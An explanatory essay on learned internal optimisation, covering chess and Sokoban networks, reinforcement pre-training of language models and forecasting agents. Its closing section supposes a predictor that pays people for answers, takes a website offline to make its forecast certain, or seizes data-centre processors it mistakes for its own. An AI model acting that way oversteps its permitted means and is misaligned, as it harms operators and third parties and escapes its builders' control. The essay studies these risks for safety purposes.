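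Shen and colleagues conclude that the equivalence is an open hypothesis. *Context Collapse* (2026) still describes two accounts of in-context learning, one in which the transformer infers a hidden task from the examples and one in which it emulates gradient descent. Both accounts can hold for the linear sequences, because the least-squares fit is also the correct inference about W. No such simple correspondence is available for natural text, where a model might recognise a familiar task without fitting anything.

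Engineers can also build the optimiser into a language model. Von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, designed a layer that uses a standard numerical solver to find the best least-squares fit to the context at every position. Their language models, with up to a billion parameters, predicted text better than transformers of the same basic design but were worse at recalling details from the context. This shows that solving least-squares problems internally is useful for predicting real text. It doesn't show that ordinary transformers learn to do so, because the designers supplied the solver and the form of its objective, and training only set the keys and values to be fitted.

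MesaNet can also vary how much computation it uses. The solver repeats its steps until the numerical error is below a tolerance, and the number of steps depends on the token, the attention head and the text. The stopping rule is based on this error rather than on how much another step would improve the prediction of the next word, so a word that is easy to predict could still take many steps.

### A chess network that looks ahead

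Leela Chess Zero is the strongest chess engine based on a neural network. The full engine uses a tree search, which explores possible continuations and returns most often to the promising ones. A network guides the search by giving each legal move a probability. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies this network without the search. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters that treats each of the board's 64 squares like a token.

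The network is a predictor. It learned from searches run with an earlier network, and its loss for choosing moves was

−Σ π(m) log p(m)

where π(m) is the fraction of the search's visits that went to move m and p(m) is the network's probability for it. This is log loss averaged over the search's preferences. The network therefore has to predict the outcome of a search in a single forward pass, much as a language model may have to predict a person's plan.

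Jenner and colleagues tested whether the chess network Leela looks ahead in positions where simple rules would probably fail. They took puzzles with one winning move, discarded those that a weaker network could solve, and kept 22,500 that Leela solved. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If Leela looks ahead, its activations on h4 should affect whether it plays the knight move, although that move doesn't involve h4.

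They tested this with activation patching, as Ma and Rui did for rhymes. They copied activations one square at a time from a slightly changed position with a different best move. At layer 10, patching the square where move 3 ends lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability from 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The largest effect in each puzzle among the squares with no special role averaged only 0.55.

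One attention head carries information from the square of move 3 back to the square of move 1. Setting the attention weight between those two squares to zero lowered the log odds of the network's top move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, a much larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 weights together. Other heads follow the way particular pieces move. When Jenner and colleagues stopped the relevant heads from passing on the consequences of move 3, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of the puzzles they used for this test. A simple probe could read the destination of move 3 from the activations with 92 per cent accuracy, against 15 per cent for a network with random weights.

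The experiments follow one line of play, so they show look-ahead but not that the network compares lines. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found similar but weaker effects for moves 5 and 7, with large differences between kinds of position. In 609 puzzles with alternative lines, disrupting the squares that mattered to one line often led the network to choose the other. This suggests that the network represents more than one continuation, but it doesn't show how the network chooses between them. It might estimate the result of each or simply favour whichever pattern is stronger.

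### Correct moves that the final layers reject

If Leela chose its move by comparing the results of its look-ahead, it should usually play a winning move that it has found. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) converted the activations after each layer into move probabilities, which show what the network would have played if the remaining layers had added nothing. But in 8,648 puzzles, the winning move had the highest probability after an intermediate layer and not in the final output. Many of these puzzles were checkmates in a few moves.

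The patching, attention and probing tests gave much the same results on these puzzles as on solved ones, so the look-ahead was still working. The winning line usually involved a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced it with a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues measured which kinds of move each layer favoured and found that the last layers shifted towards safe play. They then steered the activations at layer 13 to give less weight to the opponent's threats, which recovered 71.7 per cent of the lost solutions.

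The training objective does not explain these failures. Sandmann and colleagues ran the original kind of tree search on the puzzles, and on average it gave 93.1 per cent of its visits to the winning move, so a perfect predictor of the search would have chosen that move too. Positions like these were probably too rare in training to correct a preference for safety that is sensible in most games. The final layer does help on puzzles that the network solves.

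Leela also has an output that estimates who will win. Sandmann and colleagues used it to compare the position after the winning move with the position after the network's chosen move, and the estimate was higher for the winning move in 97 per cent of the puzzles. These estimates took separate forward passes, so they were not available when the network chose its move. They show that the network's choice in one pass is not always the move that its own evaluation rates highest. Look-ahead seems to be one of several influences on the output, and a learned rule can outweigh it.

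### Plans and pacing in Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a small warehouse until each one is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push may make a level unsolvable. Several groups have studied DRC, a recurrent network, meaning it carries its internal state from one move to the next. The version with the most evidence runs three layers three times before every move. It learned by reinforcement, with a small penalty for every step and rewards for placing boxes and finishing the level. Nobody gave it a model of the game or a search procedure.

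Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether such a network forms plans, evaluates them and acts on them. They trained probes to read, for each square, the direction from which the player would next enter it and the direction in which a box would next leave it. Together these directions traced routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In some levels the network first planned a short route, then replaced it with a longer one when the first was blocked. When the researchers made the network stand still for five steps at the start, the routes predicted its later moves more accurately.

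To test whether the network uses these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, then altered the activations to replace the short route in the plan with the long one. When they altered the final layer, the player took the long route in 98.8 per cent of trials and pushed a box along the long route in 80.6 per cent. Random changes of similar size had these effects in 27.8 and 4.1 per cent of trials.

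*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports similar results on difficult standard levels. The probe predicted at least 90 per cent of box movements 50 steps ahead. Changing a box's planned direction usually changed its movement only if the new direction would not obviously leave the box stuck.

Taufeeque and colleagues also noticed that the player sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1 and the circling achieves nothing on the board, so training ought to remove this behaviour unless it has some other benefit. They proposed that the network was gaining time to compute, since every extra step lets its layers run three more times. Finishing a level earns 10, so on those two amounts alone, an extra step only has to raise the chance of finishing by more than one percentage point to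 increase the expected reward.

Several observations support their explanation. Most of the 13,702 circles they recorded on medium levels began within the first five steps, when the plan is least complete. On hard levels, the plan's accuracy score was 51 per cent at the start of a circle and 68 per cent at the same point in other games. The score improved 60 per cent faster per step during circles. Forcing the network to stand still for six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles. When the researchers replaced a circle with the same number of forced waiting steps, the player followed its original path for at least 30 steps in at least 60 per cent of levels.

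These results do not show how the network decides when to pace. It might estimate the benefit of more thinking, or it might have learned to walk in circles whenever its plan is incomplete. Forcing the network to wait reduces pacing without further training, but both explanations predict this because waiting gives the plan time to form. The researchers also trained new networks with a smaller penalty for waiting than for moving. As the waiting penalty shrank, the networks waited more and walked less, but the total number of steps they spent waiting or walking in circles hardly changed. A network that weighed the benefit of thinking against the penalty should think longer when the penalty is smaller, unless further thinking soon stops helping. Gradient descent also adjusted each network to its penalty throughout training, so the experiment doesn't test whether a trained network would respond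 to a new penalty.

### How the Sokoban network chooses a route

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search. They defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the best. They found signs that plans changed over time, but no evidence that several plans existed at once and no measure of how good each plan was.

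Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, reached a different conclusion after examining the weights. The network's internal state includes grids that match the board, and many of these record movement in one direction. A high value in a "right" grid means that a box on that square will go right. When the researchers erased what 59 of these grids had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the 37 other grids reduced it by only 10.5 per cent.

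The weights that connect the grids extend a route one square at a time, sometimes around a corner. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a route and erase it, so the network can abandon a dead end and try another route. If two routes leave the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains. In one level with two equally good routes, both were present at first, but the slightly stronger one soon suppressed the other. After the researchers removed the weights responsible for the suppression, both routes stayed active.

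This is close to the 2024 definition of search, because the network selects one of several competing partial plans. The strength of a route also works somewhat like an estimate of its value, since targets raise it and obstacles lower it. But the strength doesn't include the penalty for each step. The network normally takes short routes only because they join up sooner and so have a head start. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the network take the longer of two routes. An accurate estimate of reward would have favoured the shorter one, so the learned objective differs from the training objective, though the difference normally does no harm.

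### Which of them are mesa-optimisers

| Network | Search | Objective | Control over how much to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence transformers | Improve one fit step by step, without comparing candidates | Squared error on the context, present through its gradient | None, since the layers are fixed |
| Leela's policy network | Looks ahead; some evidence of more than one line | A separate estimate of who will win, not shown to choose the move | None within a forward pass |
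| Sokoban network | Partial routes compete until one wins | Unblocked routes from boxes to targets, with no step penalty | Paces when its plan is poor |

The Sokoban network is the strongest candidate for an internal optimiser. Taufeeque and colleagues say it settles whether agentic mesa-optimisers exist, which is reasonable because the network makes possible routes compete. A strict reader could object that it has no separate function for scoring a complete plan, so its objective exists only in how routes grow and suppress one another. But by that standard, very few learned systems would qualify as mesa-optimisers.

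The sequence transformers are harder to classify. They learned in training to follow the gradient of a definite objective, which is optimisation in the ordinary mathematical sense. But the 2019 definition requires a search through possibilities, and a network with one attention layer computes only a single correction. It could just as well be described as applying a formula for estimating W. Calling a network an optimiser is more useful when the network is deeper and successive layers improve the same fit. Taufeeque and colleagues accept that such a network may be minimising a regression loss but deny that this is agentic behaviour.

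The evidence does not establish that Leela runs a search internally. Look-ahead is a component of search, and Cruz's evidence of alternative lines comes closer to showing one, but no experiment has shown the network scoring several lines and choosing among them. The rejected checkmates are evidence against treating the whole network as a system that pursues a win by search, though some layers could still run a search whose result other layers can override.

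The sequence transformers support part of what Hubinger and colleagues claimed in 2023. They show that training only on prediction can produce an inner optimiser whose objective agrees with prediction on the training data. However, that optimiser estimates the matrix behind the sequence, and Leela's look-ahead computes what will happen on the board, so both work on the content of the prediction. No experiment has found either kind of network planning its own computation, which the argument from limited resources requires.

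Only the Sokoban network clearly adjusts how long it computes before acting, and it has two advantages over an ordinary predictor. Its reward depends on the whole level, so a step that makes no immediate progress can still lead to a higher reward later, and the board doesn't change while the network computes. A transformer predicting a fixed text could do something similar only by writing a chain of thought before it answered.

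## Language models rewarded for thinking before they predict

A language model can gain time to compute by writing, much as the Sokoban network did by walking in circles. Several research groups now train models to write a short chain of thought before they predict ordinary text. The reward for each thought depends on how well the model then predicts the words that follow in the text, so a thought is an action that training selects for its effect on a prediction.

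### Thoughts after every token

*Quiet-STaR* (Zelikman, Harik and colleagues, 2024) started this line of work. The earlier method, STaR, needs a set of questions with known answers, while Quiet-STaR needs only text. After each token of a web page, the model writes several short thoughts, and after each thought it predicts the next few tokens of the page. A small added network, the mixing head, determines how much the prediction made after a thought replaces the one made without it. The reward for a thought is the log-probability of the true next tokens minus the average for all the thoughts at that point. Training makes thoughts with higher rewards more likely.

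Zelikman and colleagues point out that an ideal predictor would gain nothing from thinking before it predicts. A thought contains no information that the model couldn't have derived from the text, so its only benefit is the extra computation.

Quiet-STaR trained Mistral 7B, a model with seven billion parameters, on technical web pages. The model's accuracy rose from 5.9 to 10.9 per cent on school maths problems and from 36.3 to 47.2 per cent on common-sense questions, without training on either kind of question. On average, its text predictions hardly improved. The gains were mostly on tokens that are hard to predict, such as the name of a theorem or the start of the next step in a proof. On one page about magnesium nitride, a thought that began to write out the chemical reaction helped the model predict that the next words would be about heating the metal.

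### A reward for naming the next token

Dong, Dong and colleagues introduced Reinforcement Pre-Training (RPT) in June 2025. The model writes a chain of thought and then guesses the text that comes next, usually one token but possibly more. The reward is 1 if the guess exactly matches the text that follows and ends where a token ends, and 0 otherwise.

"Reinforcement Pre-Training" (RPT) started with a 14-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason about problems, and trained it on competition mathematics. On the easiest of three test sets, the original model predicted 41.6 per cent of tokens correctly without thinking. When it had to think first, it got only 3.3 per cent right, possibly because it often failed to give a usable answer. After RPT it got 45.1 per cent right. On the hardest set, the three figures were 20.4, 1.4 and 23.8 per cent. A model that can reason about mathematics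 therefore still has to learn to reason about the next token.

An all-or-nothing reward doesn't favour accurate probabilities. Suppose one word follows 70 per cent of the time and another follows the other 30 per cent. A model that predicts each word in those proportions is right 58 per cent of the time, while one that always predicts the more common word is right 70 per cent of the time. RPT therefore pushes the model towards always giving its best guess, whereas log loss is lowest when it reports probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3.

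### A reward for raising the probability of the true token

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, a paper mainly from the chip company NVIDIA, went back to probabilities. Their reward for a thought c is

r(c) = log p(x | text, c) − log p̄(x | text)

Here x is the true next token, p is the model's probability for it after the thought, and p̄ is the probability from a lagged copy of the model that doesn't think. After each training step, the copy's parameters become 99.9 per cent of their old values plus 0.1 per cent of the model's current ones. The reward resembles the one De Sabbata and colleagues used for answers to questions, but has no penalty for the length of the thought.

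The expected reward equals the reduction in expected log loss, and the proof is short. Let p*(x) be the probability that token x really follows the text. The expected log loss of a prediction q, also known as its cross-entropy, is

CE(p*, q) = −Σ p*(x) log q(x)

Averaging the reward for a fixed thought over the tokens that might follow gives

Σ p*(x) r(c) = Σ p*(x) log p(x | text, c) − Σ p*(x) log p̄(x | text)

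The first sum on the right is minus the cross-entropy of the prediction made after the thought, and the second is minus the cross-entropy of the copy's prediction. The expected reward is therefore CE(p*, p̄) − CE(p*, p). This holds because the model writes the thought before it sees the true token. Otherwise a thought could earn a high reward by stating the answer.

One round of training goes as follows:

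1. The procedure takes a document and picks one position in it at random.
2. The model writes 16 thoughts about what comes next, each up to about 2,000 tokens long.
3. The procedure finds the probability of the true token after each thought, and the lagged copy's probability without a thought, and calculates the rewards.
4. It converts each reward into an advantage, which measures how much better that thought did than the others.
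5. It adjusts the parameters to make thoughts with positive advantages more likely and the rest less likely, and limits the size of each change.
6. It updates the lagged copy.

With G thoughts, the advantage of thought i is

Aᵢ = G/(G − 1) · (rᵢ − r̄)

where r̄ is the average reward. Suppose that there are only two thoughts and that the lagged copy gives the true token a probability of 0.10. After thought A the model gives it 0.40, and after thought B only 0.05. The rewards are log(0.40/0.10) = 1.39 and log(0.05/0.10) = −0.69, with an average of 0.35. The advantages are then 2.08 and −2.08, so training makes thoughts like A more likely and thoughts like B less likely.

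The lagged copy doesn't affect these advantages, because the same number is subtracted from every reward and from their average. If the copy had given the true token a probability of 0.50, both rewards would be negative, at −0.22 and −2.30, but the advantages would still be 2.08 and −2.08. The update compares the thoughts only with one another, not with the option of not thinking. Hatamizadeh and colleagues defend this by pointing out that favouring the least harmful thought still raises the expected reward. But a model trained this way doesn't learn when it would do better not to think.

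They also prove that averaging predictions over many thoughts would do at least as well as relying on one. If the model is equally likely to have thought A or thought B, its average loss with a single thought is 1.96 nats. If it wrote both and averaged the two probabilities, it would give the true token a probability of 0.225, for a loss of 1.49 nats. The model's probability after a single thought may be its best estimate given that thought, but more thinking could still improve it.

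### Results against ordinary training

Hatamizadeh and colleagues tested RLP on two models. They compared each model's average score on mathematics and science tests with that of a version that had continued ordinary pre-training.

| Model | Stage | Ordinary pre-training | RLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Before post-training | 30.85 | 36.03 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | After post-training | 39.90 | 42.51 |
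| Nemotron-Nano-12B | Before post-training | 42.81 | 61.32 |
| Nemotron-Nano-12B | After post-training | 65.31 | 68.09 |

The paper miscalculates the smaller model's averages by dividing the total of five maths scores by six. Dividing by five raises the averages from 30.85 and 36.03 to 32.9 and 38.1, which leaves the difference between them almost unchanged. Most of that difference comes from science and general knowledge, where ordinary pre-training lowered scores. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, ordinary pre-training lowered the score from 50.1 to 42.0, while RLP raised it to 56.1. The two methods scored similarly in maths, at 36.9 and 38.1.

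Thinking takes a lot of computation, so a fair comparison should give ordinary training the same amount. In a separate experiment, Hatamizadeh and colleagues trained the ordinary version on 6 billion tokens and RLP on 170 million. RLP still averaged 43.4, compared with 38.0 for the ordinary version.

The larger model's scores fell on two sets of competition math problems, from 79.95 to 78.68 on MATH500 and from 70.63 to 57.19 on AMC23. Its largest gains were on MMLU and a harder version, MMLU-Pro, where its score rose from 24.2 to 53.1. After both versions received the same post-training, the overall lead shrank from 18.5 points to 2.8. Much of the original gain was therefore probably an ability to use existing knowledge when answering questions, which post-training teaches anyway.

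These tests measure question answering rather than text prediction. A more direct measure of prediction is loss on Wikipedia articles, which RLP reduced from 1.77 to 1.50 nats per token in the smaller model. Hatamizadeh and colleagues attribute the reduction to the thoughts.

The smaller model's average score depended heavily on how long its thoughts could be. With a limit of 64 tokens, it averaged 11.5, far below the 34.0 it had scored before any of this training. The average rose to 24.7 with 512 tokens and 42.2 with 2,048, but doubling the limit to 4,096 added almost nothing. The reward doesn't penalise length, so it gives the model no incentive to stop at 2,048 tokens, and the trainers set that limit.

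Some later methods add written thoughts to the text, and others remove them. *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025) shortens the thoughts in stages, then uses reinforcement learning to return the model to ordinary prediction without written thoughts. This is compilation in Russell and Wefald's sense, because training builds the results of deliberation into the parameters. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) first trains a model on text with a teacher model's thoughts inserted, then rewards it for good thinking before it predicts the next stretch of text. *LoopRPT* (2026) applies reinforcement pre-training to looped models, the family that includes Ouro.

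### Who chooses the thought

In RLP, the training procedure compares the results of 16 thoughts using the true token. When the model is in use, it writes one thought without estimating how much others would help. So although the reward measures how useful a thought was, the model may have learned only a rule for what to write in each kind of context.

The thoughts can contain comparisons. In an example from Dong and colleagues, the model considers whether "steps", "examples" or "methods" is most likely to follow "we can go over some". In an example from Hatamizadeh and colleagues, the text is a news story about a school ornament competition, and the model suggests in its thought that the next sentence will give a detail such as what the winning classes receive. In both examples, the model weighs possible continuations of the text rather than different ways of using its computation, such as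 rereading an earlier passage or working through a calculation.

These models also don't choose when to think. In Quiet-STaR, the model thinks after every token, and the mixing head weights each thought only after the model has written it. Zelikman and colleagues suggest moving the mixing head before the thought, so that the model could skip thoughts it expected to be useless. They expect this to be harder, because the model would have to predict the usefulness of a thought it had not yet written. Calculating the value of a computation requires this kind of estimate. In RPT, a separate small model selects the tokens it is most uncertain about, and RLP chooses positions at random.

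In *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning*, Deng, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained a model called SR²AM to control its own planning. At each turn, SR²AM decides whether to make a new plan, continue with the old one or act without planning. A plan lists proposed actions and the situation the model predicts after each. To create the training examples, another language model marked the points in existing records of reasoning where planning was necessary and wrote out the plans. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model mainly for correct answers to questions in mathematics, science, data analysis and web research.

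During reinforcement learning, the average planning horizon grew by 22.8 per cent, while the share of turns with planning rose by only 2.0 percentage points. The 30-billion-parameter version used 25.8 to 95.3 per cent fewer reasoning tokens than competitive agents of similar size.

This is better evidence of learned control over planning than any of the prediction experiments, but SR²AM is an agent with tools, and it is rewarded for completing tasks. Its decision to plan could also be a learned rule. It first learned when to plan by imitating another model's labels, and its reward includes no token penalty to weigh against the benefit of a plan. Within a plan, it predicts the results of actions, as agentic planning requires, but each plan sets out only one course of action.

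### When the reward covers a longer span

RLP rewards each thought only for its effect on the prediction of the next token. At the following position, training supplies the true text, whatever the model predicted. Hatamizadeh and colleagues prove that these rewards, averaged over a document, equal the improvement in loss for the whole document. A model can't gain by making one prediction worse to make another easier, because its predictions don't change the text and its thoughts don't carry over to the next position.

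Quiet-STaR relaxes one of these conditions by basing the reward on several tokens after the thought. Zelikman and colleagues call this a "non-myopic" loss and found that it worked better than rewarding the next token alone. Suppose one thought would reduce the loss on the next token by 0.30 nats and do nothing for later ones, while another would reduce the loss on each of the next four tokens by 0.10 nats. A reward for the next token favours the first thought, but a reward for all four favours the second, which reduces the total loss by 0.40 nats but leaves the next prediction less accurate than the first thought would have.

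This is the same trade-off as in pre-caching. Each prediction is still the model's best estimate given its thoughts, because training supplies the true text in between. Zelikman and colleagues considered letting the model write the intermediate tokens itself, but rejected this because it would teach the model to partly disregard the tokens before its prediction.

*Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to think and then write a longer span, the whole next sentence of a document. A second language model compares this sentence with the real continuation and gives a reward of 1 if the meaning matches and 0 if it doesn't. The method raised a four-billion-parameter model's score on a graduate-level science test from 31.3 to 39.4.

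Here the model's own first word remains in the sentence, and the reward can favour a word that is not the most likely one. Suppose an author begins the next sentence with "However" 60 per cent of the time and "Therefore" 40 per cent of the time. After "However" the author might make any of six equally likely points, but after "Therefore" only one. A next-token predictor should give "However" a probability of 0.6. But any particular sentence beginning with "However" has only a 10 per cent chance of matching the author's, while the one beginning with "Therefore" has a 40 per cent chance, so the model gets more reward by always writing "Therefore".

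This model is a predictor if the whole sentence counts as its prediction, because the sentence is still its best single guess. It is also correct to count each word as a prediction, but the model is then not a predictor, because it departs from its best estimate for a later gain. Anyone who reads its first word as a forecast of the next word will therefore be misled.

### Thinking in the way that suits the model

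Hubinger and colleagues expected predictors to need written reasoning to be competitive. In their account, it leads the model to predict a good reasoner, and it splits one hard prediction into several easier ones, which gives the model more computation in total.

For safety, Hubinger and colleagues planned to have the model predict what a careful human would write, including the reasoning. But the best way to divide up a problem may differ between a human and an AI, because each finds different subtasks easy. For example, a person adding up twenty prices might write down a subtotal after every five, while a model with few layers might need one after every price. If the model has to reason as a person would, it can't favour the subtasks it does best. They regard this as a serious problem overall, although they are confident that a predictor could manage its internal resources well.

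Hubinger and colleagues suggest two remedies. The user could ask the model to predict a person whose strengths and weaknesses match the model's, or a person whose job is to break problems down for an AI. The first makes the model more likely to treat the supposed person as an AI and predict what an AI would write. The second implies that the person lives in a world with AIs, which they think is probably less bad but could cause similar trouble.

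RLP and related methods avoid the problem by rewarding a thought for improving the prediction, whether or not a person would have written it. Training can therefore find whatever way of dividing up the task suits the model. Hatamizadeh and colleagues tried penalising the model for drifting from its original way of writing, but the penalty lowered the average score by 0.7 to 0.8 points, so they left it out.

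The drawback is that the thoughts are no longer predictions. Training still scores the final probability against the text, but it doesn't score the thoughts as estimates of what anyone would write. So the reasoning lacks the assurance that Hubinger and colleagues hoped to get from predicting a trustworthy person. The thoughts remain readable for now. Hatamizadeh and colleagues examined 50 of them and found them grammatical and relevant. However, Zelikman and colleagues caution that readable thoughts may not accurately represent the model's internal processing, and that their method has no safeguard against harmful but useful reasoning.

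### A forecaster that chooses its own searches

A model that forecasts real events can also look up information. It then has to choose what to search for and when to stop, as the imagined forecaster of tomorrow's forum posts would. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a model to make these choices, using questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on future events.

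Each question had already resolved, and the model had to forecast it from information published before a cut-off date 7 to 90 days earlier. It had up to ten turns, in which it could make at most three web searches, read pages, look up financial data and finally submit a probability. Filters removed anything published after the cut-off. The reward for a probability p was

r = 1 − (p − y)²

where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The squared term is the Brier score, and lower is better. Like log loss, it is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true belief.

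A search has value in the same way a computation does. If a search is equally likely to move a belief from 0.5 to 0.8 or to 0.2, it is worth 0.09, because it lowers the expected Brier score from 0.25 to 0.16. The model made eight attempts at each question, and training made the choices in the better attempts more likely. In a similar system, *FutureWorld* (2026), training treats the search queries as the model's actions but ignores the search results, because the model didn't write them.

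Afifi and colleagues trained a model with 35 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active at a time, on 2,113 questions. Its average number of attempted searches per question fell from 3.8 to 2.25, and the share of questions on which it submitted a forecast rose from 79 per cent to nearly 100. They interpret this as the model learning when not to search. Part of the change has a simpler explanation. The limit was three searches, so some of the untrained model's attempts must have exceeded it, and these wasted turns made it more likely to run out of turns before submitting a forecast. A model can learn to stay within the limit without estimating what another search would reveal.

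On 265 new questions, the trained model had an average Brier score of 0.254, slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.256 and further ahead of three other commercial models. Afifi and colleagues present this as beating frontier models at about 5 per cent of the cost. But answering 0.5 to every question would have scored 0.25, which is better than any of these models, and the market's prices scored 0.189. The models did this badly because Afifi and colleagues hid the prices from them. When given the prices, all the models came close to the market's score, but none reliably beat it.

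The clearest improvement was in calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen. The average calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128. In another run without searching, it fell from 0.170 to 0.103, so the model can become better calibrated without learning to search.

One recorded attempt shows how the trained model used its budget. The question was whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by 30 June 2026, with a cut-off of 11 June. The model started with a probability of 0.15 and updated it at each step. It kept count of its searches, and when it had one left, it tried to open a page it had already found, then used the last search. It also searched for Trump's position in the 2024 campaign, which was of little use by then. It submitted 0.20, and the meeting didn't happen.

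Keeping count of a limited resource and saving some of it for later looks like planning. But in this attempt the model never looked up the market price, which was available and would have been the most informative source. A planner that compared the expected benefit of each source should have started there. The omission may be because the main version of the model never saw prices in training. Failing to adjust to a newly available source is what one would expect from learned rules. This is only one example, though, and a planner with poor estimates of each source's value could make the same mistake.

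### Proper scores and lucky guesses

*AlphaBet* (2026) trains a forecaster to update its probabilities on a series of dates, and proves that the objective stays proper even though a forecaster that searches is choosing actions in the world. The reward is the sum of the scores for all the dates, and the best possible policy reports, on each date, the probability that the available information supports. An extra reward for correct formatting doesn't change this. The result fits the case of fixed text, because the events have already resolved and no forecast can change its own outcome.

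The proof is about the policy with the highest expected reward, which training may not find. It also requires an exactly proper score. *AlphaBet* notes that the log score is no longer exactly proper if probabilities have a minimum value. Its own implementation sets such a minimum, which prevents a single confident mistake from producing an enormous loss.

Training on single outcomes creates a different problem. If an event with a 30 per cent chance occurs, a forecast of 0.9 gets a Brier score of 0.01, while the accurate forecast of 0.3 gets a worse score of 0.49. Training then reinforces whatever reasoning led to the overconfident forecast. The errors cancel out over enough questions, but Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, warn that such rewards can teach a model to write reasoning that rationalises the outcome. RLP also uses a single outcome for each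 set of thoughts, but a text corpus supplies far more outcomes than a prediction market does.

### AI forecasters against people

AI forecasters have nearly caught up with the best human ones. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a regular contest between teams of professional forecasters and bots, which are automated forecasters built on AI models. According to Metaculus, 173 bots competed on 297 questions in the spring of 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in the summer a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in the spring of 2026.

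The best individual forecasters are still human. Four of the ten professionals did better than every bot in the summer contest, and a team of all 274 bots did much worse than the team of the best ten. On another benchmark, ForecastBench, the organisers concluded that AI models had probably caught up with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts.

These contests measure the accuracy of whole systems. A bot's builder may have fixed in advance which searches it runs and how many times it prompts a model for a forecast, so a bot can match professional forecasters even if no model inside it plans its own research.

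## A predictor that treats the outside world as its own resource

A forecaster that searches the web already relies on something outside itself, though only through tools its builders chose. Hubinger and colleagues describe a hypothetical failure in which a model that manages its internal resources well might start to treat the rest of the world as a resource too, and rearrange it to help it predict. Its goal could still be accurate prediction, but it would pursue that goal by means nobody had intended.

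### Three ways to find a password

Suppose someone picks a random eight-digit password and publishes its SHA-256 hash. A hash function turns a text into a number of fixed length, and nobody knows an efficient way to recover a text from its SHA-256 hash. A predictor reads the hash, followed by the words "the password was", and has to predict what comes next.

The predictor could guess by assigning equal probability to all 100 million possible passwords, for a loss of 18.4 nats. It could instead hash candidates until one matched, which would take at most a tenth of a second on a machine that tests a billion candidates a second. Or it could pay the author five dollars to reveal the password. Computing and paying both reduce the loss to almost nothing. If the password had sixteen digits, guessing would give a loss of 36.8 nats and finding the match could take nearly four months, but the author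 might still reveal it for five dollars.

An ordinary language model can only guess, because it must give its probabilities for the next token at the end of a forward pass and can't send the author money before then. A person could use any of the three methods, so a predictor that can't act will do worse than a person on some texts. Connecting the model to a system that can act would lower its loss on those texts, even under its original loss function.

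The formula for the value of a computation can also assign a value to a payment or an email, because it isn't restricted to events inside the network. A planner that uses the formula will keep to internal actions only if its list of options contains nothing else, or if outside actions carry a large enough penalty.

Some outside actions change the answer instead of revealing it. Unlike the password, tomorrow's posts on the Alignment Forum don't exist yet. A forecaster of those posts could ask the regular authors what they are working on. It could also take the website offline and predict with near certainty that nothing will appear.

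### The Cartesian boundary

The line a system draws between itself and its environment is called the Cartesian boundary, after Descartes, who held that the mind is separate from the physical world. A formal version uses four sets: environmental states E, observations O, internal states I and actions A. Four maps connect them:

observe: E → O

orient: O × I → I

decide: I → A

execute: E × A → E

At each step, the system uses its internal state to decide on an action, and the action changes the environment. The system then observes the new environment and updates its internal state. Any part of this process can involve chance.

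For a language model, I would contain its activations, A the lists of probabilities it can output, and O the texts it can read. E would contain everything else, including the author of the text and the rest of the data centre. A model that plans its own computation chooses between steps that change I. An idle processor on another machine in the data centre could hold intermediate results just as the model's own activations do. A planner that wrongly included that processor in I would treat taking it over as no different from using another layer.

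Even a well-informed system might not know where to draw the line between its own resources and the outside world. A chain of thought is outside the network, yet developers want models to use it. The model's parameters are electrical charges in computer chips, so they are also part of the physical world. A system that learned this might stop treating the boundary as important, so better knowledge of the world won't necessarily correct a wrong boundary.

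*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) uses the same word for a different boundary, the interface between a predictive model and the software that runs its tools and enforces its permissions. Engineers can strengthen that interface regardless of what the model treats as part of itself.

### Why behaviour reveals so little

Many different aims can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a woman refuses to enter a perfect virtual-reality simulation. She may care about the real world, or she may care only about her own experiences and intensely dislike the experience of entering one. The second explanation is more contrived, but it predicts the same choices. Behaviour rules out many aims only in very simple environments. If the environment is a single switch and an agent flips it at every step, the agent can't simply prefer one position of the switch to the other.

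The same problem arises with two predictors that differ only in their boundaries. Both would guess the password if they couldn't contact the author, or if they could but didn't expect the result to be worth the payment. They would behave differently only when an outside action seemed available and worthwhile.

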